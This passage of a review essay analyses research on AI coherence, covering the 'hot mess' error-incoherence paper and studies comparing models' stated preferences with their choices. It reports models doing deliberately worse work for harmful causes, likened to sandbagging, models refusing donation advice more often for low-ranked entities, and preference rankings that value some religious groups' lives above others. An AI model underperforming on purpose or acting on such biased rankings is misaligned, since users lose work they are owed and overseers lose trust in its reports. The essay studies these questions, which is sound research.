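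The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the failures have three causes, which need different remedies. A model may forget something it read early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post proposes reminding the model of the relevant information just before the decision, or giving it a way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both would suggest a problem with its values. These tests are useful, but the post reports no results from them. Its prediction that forgetting causes most of the incoherence fits long software tasks better than exams, where the question is short. If a model's values are at fault, it should mostly fail the same way each time, so its failures would count mainly as bias.

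### Difficulty and reasoning length

Harder tasks cause more mistakes, but the random share of those mistakes doesn't have to rise, since a model with a misconception will make the same mistake every time. One commenter thought the length finding was trivial because they believed the random share had to rise unless deliberate misbehaviour increased too, and they saw no reason why it would.

Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing short and long attempts at the same question. Another critic pointed out that this may not be enough. A short, plausible argument might support only one or two of the answer options, while a longer one could support any of them. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever model was answering.

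This is a gap in the design, but the experiments with reasoning budgets provide some evidence against the explanation. If longer arguments made more options plausible, larger budgets should have made the answers vary more, but for most models they slightly reduced error-incoherence. Even if the critic is right, the correlation is useful, since a developer could treat an unusually long attempt as a warning and run the task again.

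### What the change of wording fixed

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues renamed their measure "error-incoherence", and they state in the revised paper that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence at the same time. In the blog post, they now call the results "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence", and they replaced a closing point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with one about the limits of their method.

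These changes address the complaint about the name, but the paper applies them inconsistently. The revised abstract uses the new term in the sentences before and after its claim about size, but keeps the old one in the claim itself, that in several settings "larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". One heading in the paper describes larger systems as "sometimes" more incoherent, and a figure caption uses "often". The abstract also still predicts "more incoherent behavior" on harder tasks, although the experiments measured the make-up of errors, not behaviour in general.

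Renaming the measure does not fix the formula's dependence on accuracy. The revision also kept the conclusion that the critics found least justified, that safety researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking than about a capable system pursuing a wrong goal of its own. Months after the revision, Graham and colleagues still took the paper to claim that coherence degrades with model size, which is an understandable reading given the unchanged sentence in the abstract.

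## How both trends can hold at once

The two findings may be compatible, because they may describe different properties or the same property under different conditions. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many one-letter answers and looked for an order in them. Hägele and colleagues scored single attempts at tasks with right answers and measured how much of the error was random. At least six explanations could account for the difference.

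Graham and colleagues present the two findings together and call the question "a matter of dispute", but they re-measure the errors without trying to reconcile the findings. Most of the explanations come from researchers who mentioned them in passing while arguing for something else. The examples that follow use invented numbers to show that an explanation is possible, and only experiments could test whether it is true.

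### An amount and a share

The simplest explanation depends only on what the two measures capture. Preference tests respond to how much a model's answers vary, while error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from this variation. The variation can therefore fall while its share of the error rises, if the rest of the error falls proportionally more.

| Illustration | Smaller model | Larger model |
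|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total error | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The larger model's variance is half that of the smaller one, but its error-incoherence is twice as high. Only the ratio of the two parts matters, because the definition can be rewritten as

Error-incoherence = 1 / (1 + Bias² / Variance)

Bias² fell to an eighth and variance to a half, so the ratio of bias² to variance dropped from 2 to 0.5. Preference questions have no right answer, so there is no bias in this sense, and a preference test would measure only the fall in variance.

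The arithmetic comes from Hägele and colleagues, though they don't apply it to preferences. It also fits the re-scored exam answers, in which larger models changed their answers less often.

However, the arithmetic can't explain the finding about reasoning length, where variance rose along with its share of the error. It also doesn't explain why bias should shrink faster than variance as models grow.

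### Ordered but noisy choices

A model can have a consistent ranking on average and still contradict it in individual answers. Mazeika and colleagues designed their method to allow for this, because real preferences often break transitivity in some comparisons. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how a model's values change with its job, describes their approach as treating the remaining inconsistencies as random variation.

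Suppose three outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 1.04, 0.52 and 0, and the denominator in Thurstone's formula is 1 for every pair. The model will then choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 85%, so a single scale fits all three percentages. If the model chose A over C only 70% of the time, no scale with the same denominator for every pair would fit, because A would be further above C than above B and so should be chosen over C more often.

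If a researcher asks each question once, a circle can arise in two ways:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with a probability of 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.07.
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, with a probability of 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.08.

About 15% of single draws are circular, compared with 25% for random answers. If the researcher asks each question twenty times and takes the majority answer, the figure falls to about 0.1%.

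Someone who gives a model a task usually gets a single attempt. Pooling many answers removes noise from preference data, but that noise remains in each attempt at a task, where Hägele and colleagues measured it. When they averaged many answers from o4-mini, the random share of its error fell, as this explanation would predict.

Pooling affects how orderly a model looks, but it doesn't by itself make the two trends go in opposite directions. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, the formula gives A a 99.5% chance of beating C, and only 1.4% of single draws are circular. More capable models choose more decisively, so their single answers to short questions should also have become more orderly. For both trends to hold, the noise would have to shrink on short choices and persist on hard tasks, and pooling doesn't explain why it would.

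It also doesn't cover the reversals in the ladder experiment, where Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Repeated draws hardly vary at that setting, so most of the reversals must come from something fixed, such as the wording of an option. A model whose preferences depend on wording has a different problem from one whose answers vary at random.

### Local and global coherence

A model could be consistent across single, short choices (local coherence) without behaving consistently with one goal over a whole long task or across many situations (global coherence). The preference experiments mostly measure local coherence, whereas Sohl-Dickstein's original conjecture was about global coherence. He set out the conjecture in a 2023 post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which describes people as a hot mess partly because their objectives change over time.

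*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum post, defines a still more demanding version of coherence. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and it always takes the action with the highest expected value according to one fixed utility function over states of the world. The post considers such systems unlikely, but calls this low-confidence speculation. A model could pass every pairwise test in the preference experiments without coming close to this standard, because those tests involve no sequence of actions.

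Task length alone can make preference coherence and behavioural coherence diverge. Suppose a smaller model slips on 5% of the steps in a task and a larger one on 1%. If slips are independent and a single uncorrected slip ruins the task, a model's chance of success is its chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Illustration: chance of success | 5% slip rate | 1% slip rate | 1% slip rate, nine slips in ten corrected |
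|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The larger model does better at either length. But if people give the smaller model 10-step tasks and the larger one 100-step tasks, the larger one will succeed less often, 37% of the time against 60%, because its slip rate is five times lower but its tasks are ten times longer. With a 1% slip rate, it could match the smaller model's 60% on tasks of up to 51 steps.

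Sohl-Dickstein came close to this explanation when he predicted that smarter models would make more incoherent errors mainly because people would give them longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues add the part about correction, but the last column of the table would be hard to achieve where a model can't undo its actions.

The assumptions are crude, since many slips do no harm and one mistake often leads to another. A more serious limit is that the table shows how often a model fails, not how random its failures are. To connect the two, suppose the model with the 1% slip rate also has a misconception that makes it always fail the same 5% of tasks. On the other 95%, it succeeds with the probabilities in the table. If a test scores each run as a pass or a fail, error-incoherence is 0.16 for one-step tasks, 0.58 for 10 steps and 0.34 for 100 steps.

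So the random share of error rises with task length and then falls. It falls because pass-or-fail scoring counts a model that fails nearly every run as biased, even if something different goes wrong each time. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share rose on software tasks as the number of actions grew. Independent slips can produce that rise, but only while the model still succeeds fairly often.

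Global coherence can also fail across situations. Graham and colleagues use a formula that helps here, although they applied it to different wordings of factual questions:

Total spread = spread between situations + spread within each situation

They measure spread by entropy. A model might always tell users about flaws in their business plans when it works as a tutor and never when it works as a sales assistant. Its spread within each job would be zero, but pooling equal numbers of answers from both jobs would give a total of ln 2, or 0.69, all of it between situations. The model would look perfectly consistent in a preference test that used only one of the jobs. According to Graham and colleagues, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found this kind of inconsistency: the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing.

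Some evidence points the other way. When Mazeika and colleagues repeated their preference questions at ten points in a growing software log, the model's utilities barely changed. But the model only had to choose a letter each time, so the result doesn't establish that it would have kept to one goal while doing the software work.

### Stated and enacted preferences

Larger models may only become better at describing a consistent ranking, not at acting on it. Wang and colleagues note that people's stated preferences differ systematically from the preferences their choices reveal, and that AI systems may have the same gap.

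Suppose a model always ranks A above B above C when asked, but when it acts, it goes against each pairwise preference 20% of the time, independently. Its stated preferences are never circular. Its choices are circular if it reverses only the one between A and C, or if it reverses the other two and keeps that one. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If training made the stated preferences of more capable models more consistent but left the 20% unchanged, stated preferences would become more coherent with capability, while choices would not.

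The difference between what models say and what they do can't be the main explanation. Wang and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in more capable models even when the models had to carry out the task they chose. Hägele and colleagues' exam experiments used multiple-choice questions, which resemble the preference questions in format, and the random share of error still rose with reasoning length.

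Even before a model acts, the preferences it states in free text can differ from those fitted to its letter answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the answer matched the option with the highest fitted score. The largest models named that option just over 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches could be noise in single answers, and some could mean that a ranking fitted to letter answers doesn't fully carry over to free text.

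### A settled objective with unsteady execution

A model might have a settled aim but pursue it unsteadily. Hägele and colleagues note that developers must train a language model both to pursue an objective and to have the objective they intended, and that it isn't clear which property will be more robust. In their toy experiment, larger networks aimed closer to the right point, but their scatter shrank more slowly than their aim improved. If language models develop in the same way, answers to preference questions would reflect the settled aim, and long tasks would expose the unsteady execution.

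This would give a reason for the bias to fall faster than the variance, which the arithmetic of amounts and shares lacks. But it works only if the settled objective is the right one. In this illustration, the first column is the distance between the point a model aims at and the point its developers wanted:

| Illustration | Distance of aim from target | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
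|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Larger model, nearly right objective | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Larger model, wrong objective | 2 | 0.75 | 4.75 | 0.16 |

Both larger models have settled aims and are equally steady, so a test of preference coherence could give them the same score. The first fails mostly at random, while the second pursues the wrong thing slightly more steadily than the smaller model does, and its failures are more systematic.

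This affects how far exam results generalise, because a bad objective would hardly change a model's exam score. To learn whether the reassuring or the worrying case applies, researchers would need tasks on which the model's measured preferences conflict with what the developers want. If it failed in consistent ways on those tasks, a high share of random errors on ordinary exams would not be very reassuring.

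The explanation also assumes that the ranking in the choice data is an objective, meaning something the model would act to bring about. A coherent ranking doesn't have to be one, as the research organisation AI Impacts explains on its wiki, drawing on the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others, so coherence in this sense doesn't require goal-directed behaviour. A model might rank 500 outcomes in perfect order and never act to bring one about, in which case its behaviour couldn't be explained as the unsteady pursuit of an objective.

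Mazeika and colleagues claim that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. Their evidence is that these utilities match the models' free-form answers, so the claim needs evidence from the models' actions before it can support this explanation.

### Artefacts of measurement

If one of the trends comes only from how researchers measured it, there is less to reconcile. Graham and colleagues make this argument about the effect of model size on error-incoherence, whose formula can reward a model for solving more questions. A similar argument applies to the preference measures.

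Suppose two models hold the same firm ranking, but the smaller one mixes up the letters A and B in 20% of its answers. The smaller model's recorded preferences will split 80–20, while the larger model's will be unanimous. From the smaller model to the larger, decisiveness will rise from 80% to 100%, the lowest achievable loss will fall from 0.50 to zero, and single-draw cycles will fall from 16% to none (by the same calculation as in the example of enacted preferences). The larger model is only better at following the answer format, and its values are no more coherent than the smaller one's.

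This example explains the fall in cycles less well if the researchers pooled the answers before counting cycles. With twenty answers to each question, a 20% rate of mix-ups would almost never reverse a majority, so the smaller model would already have nearly no cycles. Mazeika and colleagues report a sharp fall in cycles as capability rises. With pooled answers, that fall would require the weakest models to confuse the letters nearly half the time, or to have less orderly preferences as well.

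*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes using the axioms of rational choice to evaluate models without answer keys, says that the strength of the preference finding "remains contested". It cites the incoherence that Ajayi and colleagues found with the ladders. The evidence for either trend could be partly an artefact, showing the right direction but exaggerating the size.

### Separate predictions for size, length and difficulty

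In its summary of *The Hot Mess of AI*, Anthropic asks what failures look like "as models become more intelligent and tackle harder tasks". This question combines a change in the model with a change in the task, but the explanations make different predictions only if researchers vary the two separately.

Researchers can vary model size most easily, by giving the same tasks to several models from one family. To vary length, they could ask a model to copy 10 or 100 receipts into a ledger, since each added receipt is about as easy as the last. To vary difficulty, they could compare questions that need about the same amount of reasoning but different amounts of knowledge. The predictions in the table follow from the worked examples, and the researchers who suggested the explanations haven't necessarily endorsed these predictions.

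| Explanation | Larger model, same tasks | Longer task, equally easy steps | Harder task, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amount and a share | Variance falls, and its share rises wherever bias² falls faster | No prediction | No prediction |
| Ordered but noisy choices | Pooled answers look orderly even where single answers don't | Single answers scatter more, but the pooled ranking stays the same | Options that are close in value cause most of the cycles |
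| Local and global coherence | Success rises at every length | Success falls with each added step, and the random share rises before it falls | Each step goes wrong more often, so success falls at a shorter length |
| Stated and enacted preferences | Stated choices become more orderly and enacted ones don't | The gap appears even in short tasks | The gap is about the same for easy and hard tasks |
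| Settled objective, unsteady execution | The aim settles before the execution does, so the random share rises if the objective is right | Variance grows, but the model's account of its goal stays the same | Variance grows, with no change in the goal |
| Artefact of the error formula | The share rises with accuracy, but wrong answers agree as often as before | The share falls if accuracy falls | The share falls if accuracy falls |
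| Artefact of the answer format | Preference trends disappear among models that follow the format equally well | No prediction | No prediction |

Some of the explanations can be true together. The distinction between an amount and a share is compatible with all the others because it describes how errors add up, whatever causes them. Global incoherence and unsteady execution both predict that variance grows with length, so they may be hard to tell apart from task results alone. One way to distinguish them would be to interrupt a long task at several points and ask the model what it is trying to achieve. A model with a settled objective should give the same answer each time, even in runs that end badly. If the answers change, the goal itself is drifting.

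The existing results on model size don't fit neatly into the table, because Hägele and colleagues classed the exam questions with the longest reasoning as the hardest, which mixes difficulty with length. Larger models would show the reported pattern if their coherence were local and didn't extend to long reasoning. They would also show it if the error formula counted them as more incoherent for sometimes solving questions that smaller models always miss.

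## Experiments comparing stated preferences with actions

Testing whether larger models act as coherently as they talk requires separate measurements of how well a model's actions fit a single ranking and how closely that ranking matches the one the model states. Suppose a model says it prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to $10, but when it acts, it always takes the $10 over the kayak and either of them over the horse. Its statements and its actions each fit a ranking perfectly, but the rankings are opposites, so its stated preferences can't be trusted even though its behaviour is coherent. Most studies that report a gap between stated and enacted preferences measure only the mismatch, so even a large gap wouldn't show that models' behaviour is less coherent than what they say.

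Researchers use "revealed preference" for two kinds of experiment. In one, the model's choice has a real effect, because the model must do the task it picked or a user gets different help. In the other, the model only answers a more detailed hypothetical question. This can show that context changes a model's answers, but it still only tests what the model says it would do.

### Free-form answers

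Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. Across models, this share rose with capability, as measured by MMLU accuracy (correlation 0.873).

Whether 60% is high depends on how many options there are. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative to Thurstone's, each option has a weight, and its chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the options offered. If the favourite painting has a weight of 4 and nine others have a weight of 1 each, the favourite wins 80% of its paired comparisons but only 31% (4 in 13) of open choices among all ten. An AI model could therefore follow the same preferences in free text as in pairs and still name its favourite much less often in free text.

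Differences in knowledge may explain some of the trend, because a small model may not know which paintings hang in a particular museum and so may be unable to name a favourite. The fire is hypothetical, so the test compares two formats for stating a preference rather than a stated preference with an action.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues had twenty models choose between two options, write the letter of their choice on the first line, and then carry it out. In one experiment the options were questions, most of them from Quora. In another they were work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations. A third experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures.

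To look for circular preferences, the researchers used 200 questions in ten categories. Each model compared the first question in each category with the first question in every other category, then did the same for the second questions, and so on. This produced 900 pairs and 2,400 sets of three questions. Each model saw each pair only once, so the count of circular preferences includes the run-to-run noise that Mazeika and colleagues averaged out. The GDPval experiment used the same method with 180 tasks from nine sectors.

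The table gives the correlation between capability, measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the logarithm of cycle probability. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so outliers affect it less.

| Choices | Models | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Questions | 14 without strong position bias | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
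| Work tasks | 13 without strong position bias | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

Position bias creates cycles in a model's preferences. The researchers randomised which option came first, so if a model always picked the first one, its choices between the options would be random and a quarter of its triples would be circular. Some models came close to this, including Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1 on the work tasks. The researchers excluded models whose bias would make them pick one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

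The exclusions weaken the trend and also make it harder to detect. On the work tasks, they removed seven models, five of which score 24 or lower on the capability index, and left only three models in that range. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.55 to be statistically significant. The observed correlation is −0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.70 to 0.35, so the result for work tasks is compatible with no trend or with one as strong as the trend for questions.

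Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative because they regard circular choices as incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how orderly a model's choices will look to a user. The filtered results are more relevant to whether larger models have more settled preferences about work, because a habit of picking the first option isn't a preference about work. Mazeika and colleagues pooled results from both option orders, which removes most of this effect, so the two studies' cycle counts measure somewhat different things.

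The evidence is better for preference strength, which the researchers defined as how far the fitted probability of choosing an option lies from 50%, after removing the estimated effect of position. Preference strength rose with capability for both questions (correlation 0.51) and work tasks (0.55). But a model can have strong preferences that are circular, so this result can't replace the missing evidence on cycles.

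Reasoning may also explain why the more capable models made more orderly choices. The six least capable models in the set answered without reasoning, while the six most capable reasoned always or when they judged it useful. Models that reasoned had much smaller position biases, averaging 94 against 230 for questions and 101 against 417 for work tasks, where the exclusion threshold was 200. Because capability and reasoning rise together in this set, their effects can't be separated. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other measures of how advanced a model is, including its release date. Before any exclusions, the correlations between these measures and cycles ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 for questions and from −0.41 to −0.63 for work tasks.

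### Whether one choice enacts a preference

Wang and colleagues borrow their justification from behavioural economics: people who receive what they pick have a reason to pick what they want. A person who chooses to sort 160 words instead of 80 gives up time. Nobody knows whether a model gives up anything by writing a longer list. If it doesn't, we learn little more from the task than from a hypothetical question.

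The experiment with shorter and longer jobs gives some evidence that the work itself affects models' choices. It compared three tedious tasks, including alphabetical sorting, with three creative ones, including writing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. That difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reasoned (a correlation of 0.83) and, less certainly, among the nine that never did (0.58, p = 0.10). Developers seem unlikely to have trained this on purpose, since customers want tedious work done.

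The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. All else being equal, they would choose such a question over a comfortable one only about one time in seven. A model asked whether it values honesty would presumably say yes, so the choice may be more informative than the statement here, but Wang and colleagues did not ask. They also did not have the models choose between the same tasks hypothetically, which would have shown whether having to do the work changed the choices.

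A model that makes one choice and then does a short task acts on a preference in a narrow sense, because the choice determines what it does next. But the model is still explicitly asked to choose, in nearly the same format as in the hypothetical experiments. In the GDPval experiment, the researchers also cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money. The models didn't know this would happen, so it can't have affected their choices, but nobody saw whether a model carried on with the task it had picked. The results are good evidence that more capable models also choose more consistently when the choice has consequences, at least between questions. They don't show whether the preferences affect a model's work when nobody asks about them.

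### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models' stated preferences predict their actions in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five leading models which they preferred in each pair drawn from 72 entities to which a user might donate. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings closely matched those from the pairwise choices, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the researchers then gave the models requests from simulated users and looked for signs of the same preferences.

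The models' donation advice closely followed their stated preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the rank correlation between recommendations and preferences was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. It was 0.80 to 0.91 when the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities. However, asking a model which entity it prefers is close to asking which one a user should give to. The researchers also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

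Refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Every model refused more often to recommend a donation when the pair included an entity it ranked low, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also changed their reasons, nearly always saying that giving was a personal decision when they refused in cases involving their favourite entities, but saying so only 51% to 61% of the time in cases involving their least favourite. A common cause could explain some of this, since a developer's training might both lower a controversial entity in the ranking and make the model reluctant to discuss it.

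The link between stated preferences and actions was much weaker when the preference had no bearing on the task. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. A third had a negative correlation of −0.24, which was statistically significant only on a second set of questions, and the remaining two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required using tools or finding security flaws, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

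Slama and colleagues didn't disclose which models they tested, so their results can't be related to model capability. They also kept reasoning to a minimum to elicit automatic rather than deliberate responses. With more reasoning, a model might identify who benefits from its work and either act on that or conclude that it shouldn't matter.

### Paying a model with an outcome it prefers

Slama and colleagues measured correct answers, which extra effort can do little to increase. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman instead had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in some country, if the model's text was selected as the best.

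The researchers had already fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not know what was at stake, saw each pair of texts in both orders and judged which was better. The experiment produced 8,400 comparisons.

The judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. If the incentive had no effect, the figure would be 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit when analysed separately. The work was just as good when no outcome was offered.

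Other instructions did change the quality:

| Change to the prompt | Texts judged better | Combinations with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A favoured outcome instead of a disfavoured one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An appeal to try hard because the competition matters | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

These comparisons rule out the explanations that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges couldn't tell better work from worse. The effect of a favoured outcome is 3.6 points above chance at the top of its confidence interval, compared with 26.8 for the appeal to try hard.

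In a further test, the researchers made success benefit harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. The judges preferred the texts written for these causes to texts written for a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So the models did react to the consequences of success, at least when those were objectionable. Zhou and Ackerman compare this to sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. But training against helping with harm may have made the models answer such requests worse without comparing outcomes.

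One could object that a model trained as an assistant might prefer one outcome to another and still coherently work equally hard for both. A good translator may prefer one country to another and still translate equally well for both, because she cares more about doing the job properly than about who benefits. This objection is somewhat weaker because the models did better when told to try hard. Their usual performance was evidently below their best, so a strong desire for the outcome could have improved it.

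It is also unclear whether the models believed the sponsor was real, but the same doubt applies to any experiment that offers a model something outside the conversation, and the models did react to the harmful outcomes under the same conditions. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes an experiment of the same design, notes that the rankings included disturbing preferences, such as valuing the lives of atheists and Muslims above those of Christians. If such rankings don't affect how well a model works, one way they could do harm is less of a concern. That reassurance may not apply to every kind of help, given the refusals that Slama and colleagues found.

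The seven models ranged from a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen to leading models from several companies, and the incentive failed for all of them. These results give no sign that the gap between ranking and effort changes with capability, but Zhou and Ackerman did not set out to measure a trend, and seven models are too few to detect a weak one.

### Reported costs and actual decisions

The experiments with donations and incentives compare a ranking with behaviour that may have little to do with it. A more direct approach is to ask a model how bad it considers different mistakes relative to each other, and then check whether its decisions are consistent with its answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), using medical cases covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. A model could decide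 that the patient had the condition, decide that the patient didn't, or defer. The choices were hypothetical, but the model had to weigh specific evidence.

The researchers first asked the model for the probability *p* that the patient was ill. If *c*FP is the cost of a false alarm, *c*FN the cost of missing an illness and *c*D the cost of deferring, the expected cost of each decision is

Diagnose illness: (1 − *p*) × *c*FP

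Diagnose no illness: *p* × *c*FN

Defer: *c*D

A rational decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the probability of illness, *p*, is 0.3 and the model's stated costs are 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 1 for deferring. Diagnosing illness, diagnosing no illness and deferring then have expected costs of 0.7, 3 and 1, so the model should diagnose illness. If it defers, its choice fits different costs, such as 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, which give expected costs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained all of a model's decisions. They allowed for noise by assuming that the model usually, but not always, picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

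The table shows how often a model chose the lowest-cost option under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own earlier estimate of *p* to the question and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with the model's estimate of *p* in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
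| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own decisions inaccurately, and they tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Asking about a specific case instead of the general problem didn't consistently improve their descriptions. Their decisions were fairly orderly, the opposite of what one would expect if models talked coherently but acted incoherently.

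The comparison favours the inferred costs, however, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which a low cost of deferring explains perfectly, so high consistency can mean only that a model is cautious. The rise in the last column also needs qualifying. When the question included a probability, the models deferred less, and the costs inferred from their decisions changed. Their decisions were therefore orderly within each version of the question but not consistent between versions.

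Four configurations are too few to show a trend with capability. The two versions of GPT-5 give the most useful comparison, since they differ mainly in reasoning. With minimal reasoning, the inferred costs explained 58 points more of the decisions than the reported costs did. With high reasoning, the gap was 17 points. Most of this narrowing came from the reported costs matching the decisions better, since the inferred costs fitted the decisions only slightly less well with more reasoning.

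Games allow a similar comparison in which choices have consequences, if only within the game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions to estimate how much they care about their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then uses those estimates to predict what the models do in a game's final round. No later moves remain, so a model can't do badly because it planned poorly. The estimates also allow for imperfect decisions. Even so, predictions and outcomes differed, most consistently on the model's own monetary payoff. The mismatch on partners' payoffs and the environment varied with the game and the model. The study measures disagreement between answers and play, so it doesn't show that play was less orderly than the answers.

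### Principles and detailed hypothetical cases

Several studies compare a general principle with a hypothetical case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paired each with more specific scenarios. In one scenario, the model controls a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits somebody else. The researchers measured how often a model endorsed a principle in ten rewordings of the general question and how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The deviation is the difference:

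*D* = |P(principle, given the scenario) − P(principle)|

If a model endorses sacrificing one person to save five in nine of ten rewordings but swerves in only half the scenarios, *D* is 0.4. *D* averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reached 1, meaning it always stated one principle and always followed the other.

Some deviation would occur by chance. If a model answered each way half the time, two samples of ten answers would differ by about 0.18 on average. A change in the scenario can also justify a change of answer. One version of the car scenario has two people in the car's alternative path instead of one, and somebody who accepts one death to save five might refuse to accept two without being inconsistent.

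In other pairs, the general question and the scenario don't test the same preference. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but the scenario tells the model that it is a man called Peter and makes him choose between two women. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to this kind of role-play, and also to treating a forced guess at a nurse's or an engineer's pronoun as gender bias. Wang and colleagues object more fundamentally that a model has no reason to think it is really controlling a car, so they don't count the scenarios as revealed preferences at all. That seems right, although the study does show that small changes in a hypothetical question can reverse the answer.

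Wang and colleagues also cite *Knowing But Not Doing* by Huang and colleagues (2026), which found that different models state almost identical values but often don't act in line with them. This agreement is between models, so it doesn't show how orderly any single model's behaviour is.

The gap can reverse between generations of models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares how much models say they trust algorithms and human experts with the trust their choices imply. The original experiments used models from 2024, which favoured humans more in their statements than in their choices. In January 2026, newer models favoured humans more in their choices than in their statements. This reversal makes it hard to describe the gap as growing or shrinking with capability.

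The most direct evidence on capability comes from *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov, Nottingham and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The researchers ranked each model's values twice, first from its abstract comparisons between them and then from its choices between actions in 3,000 detailed but hypothetical dilemmas. They varied whether a model could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" instead of choosing.

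When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised it considerably. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because the ranking now used only the comparisons in which the model picked a side. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models gave them so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

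The researchers checked whether stated preferences matched choices more closely in more capable models, using the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another general measure of capability. The rank correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 (p = 0.47) when models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, 0.58 (p = 0.02) when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions, and −0.04 (p = 0.88) when they were allowed in both. Correcting for the three arrangements tested raises the p-value of 0.02 to 0.06. In this experiment, then, more capable models showed closer agreement in only one arrangement, and even that result is marginal.

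## Tests and incidents involving long tasks

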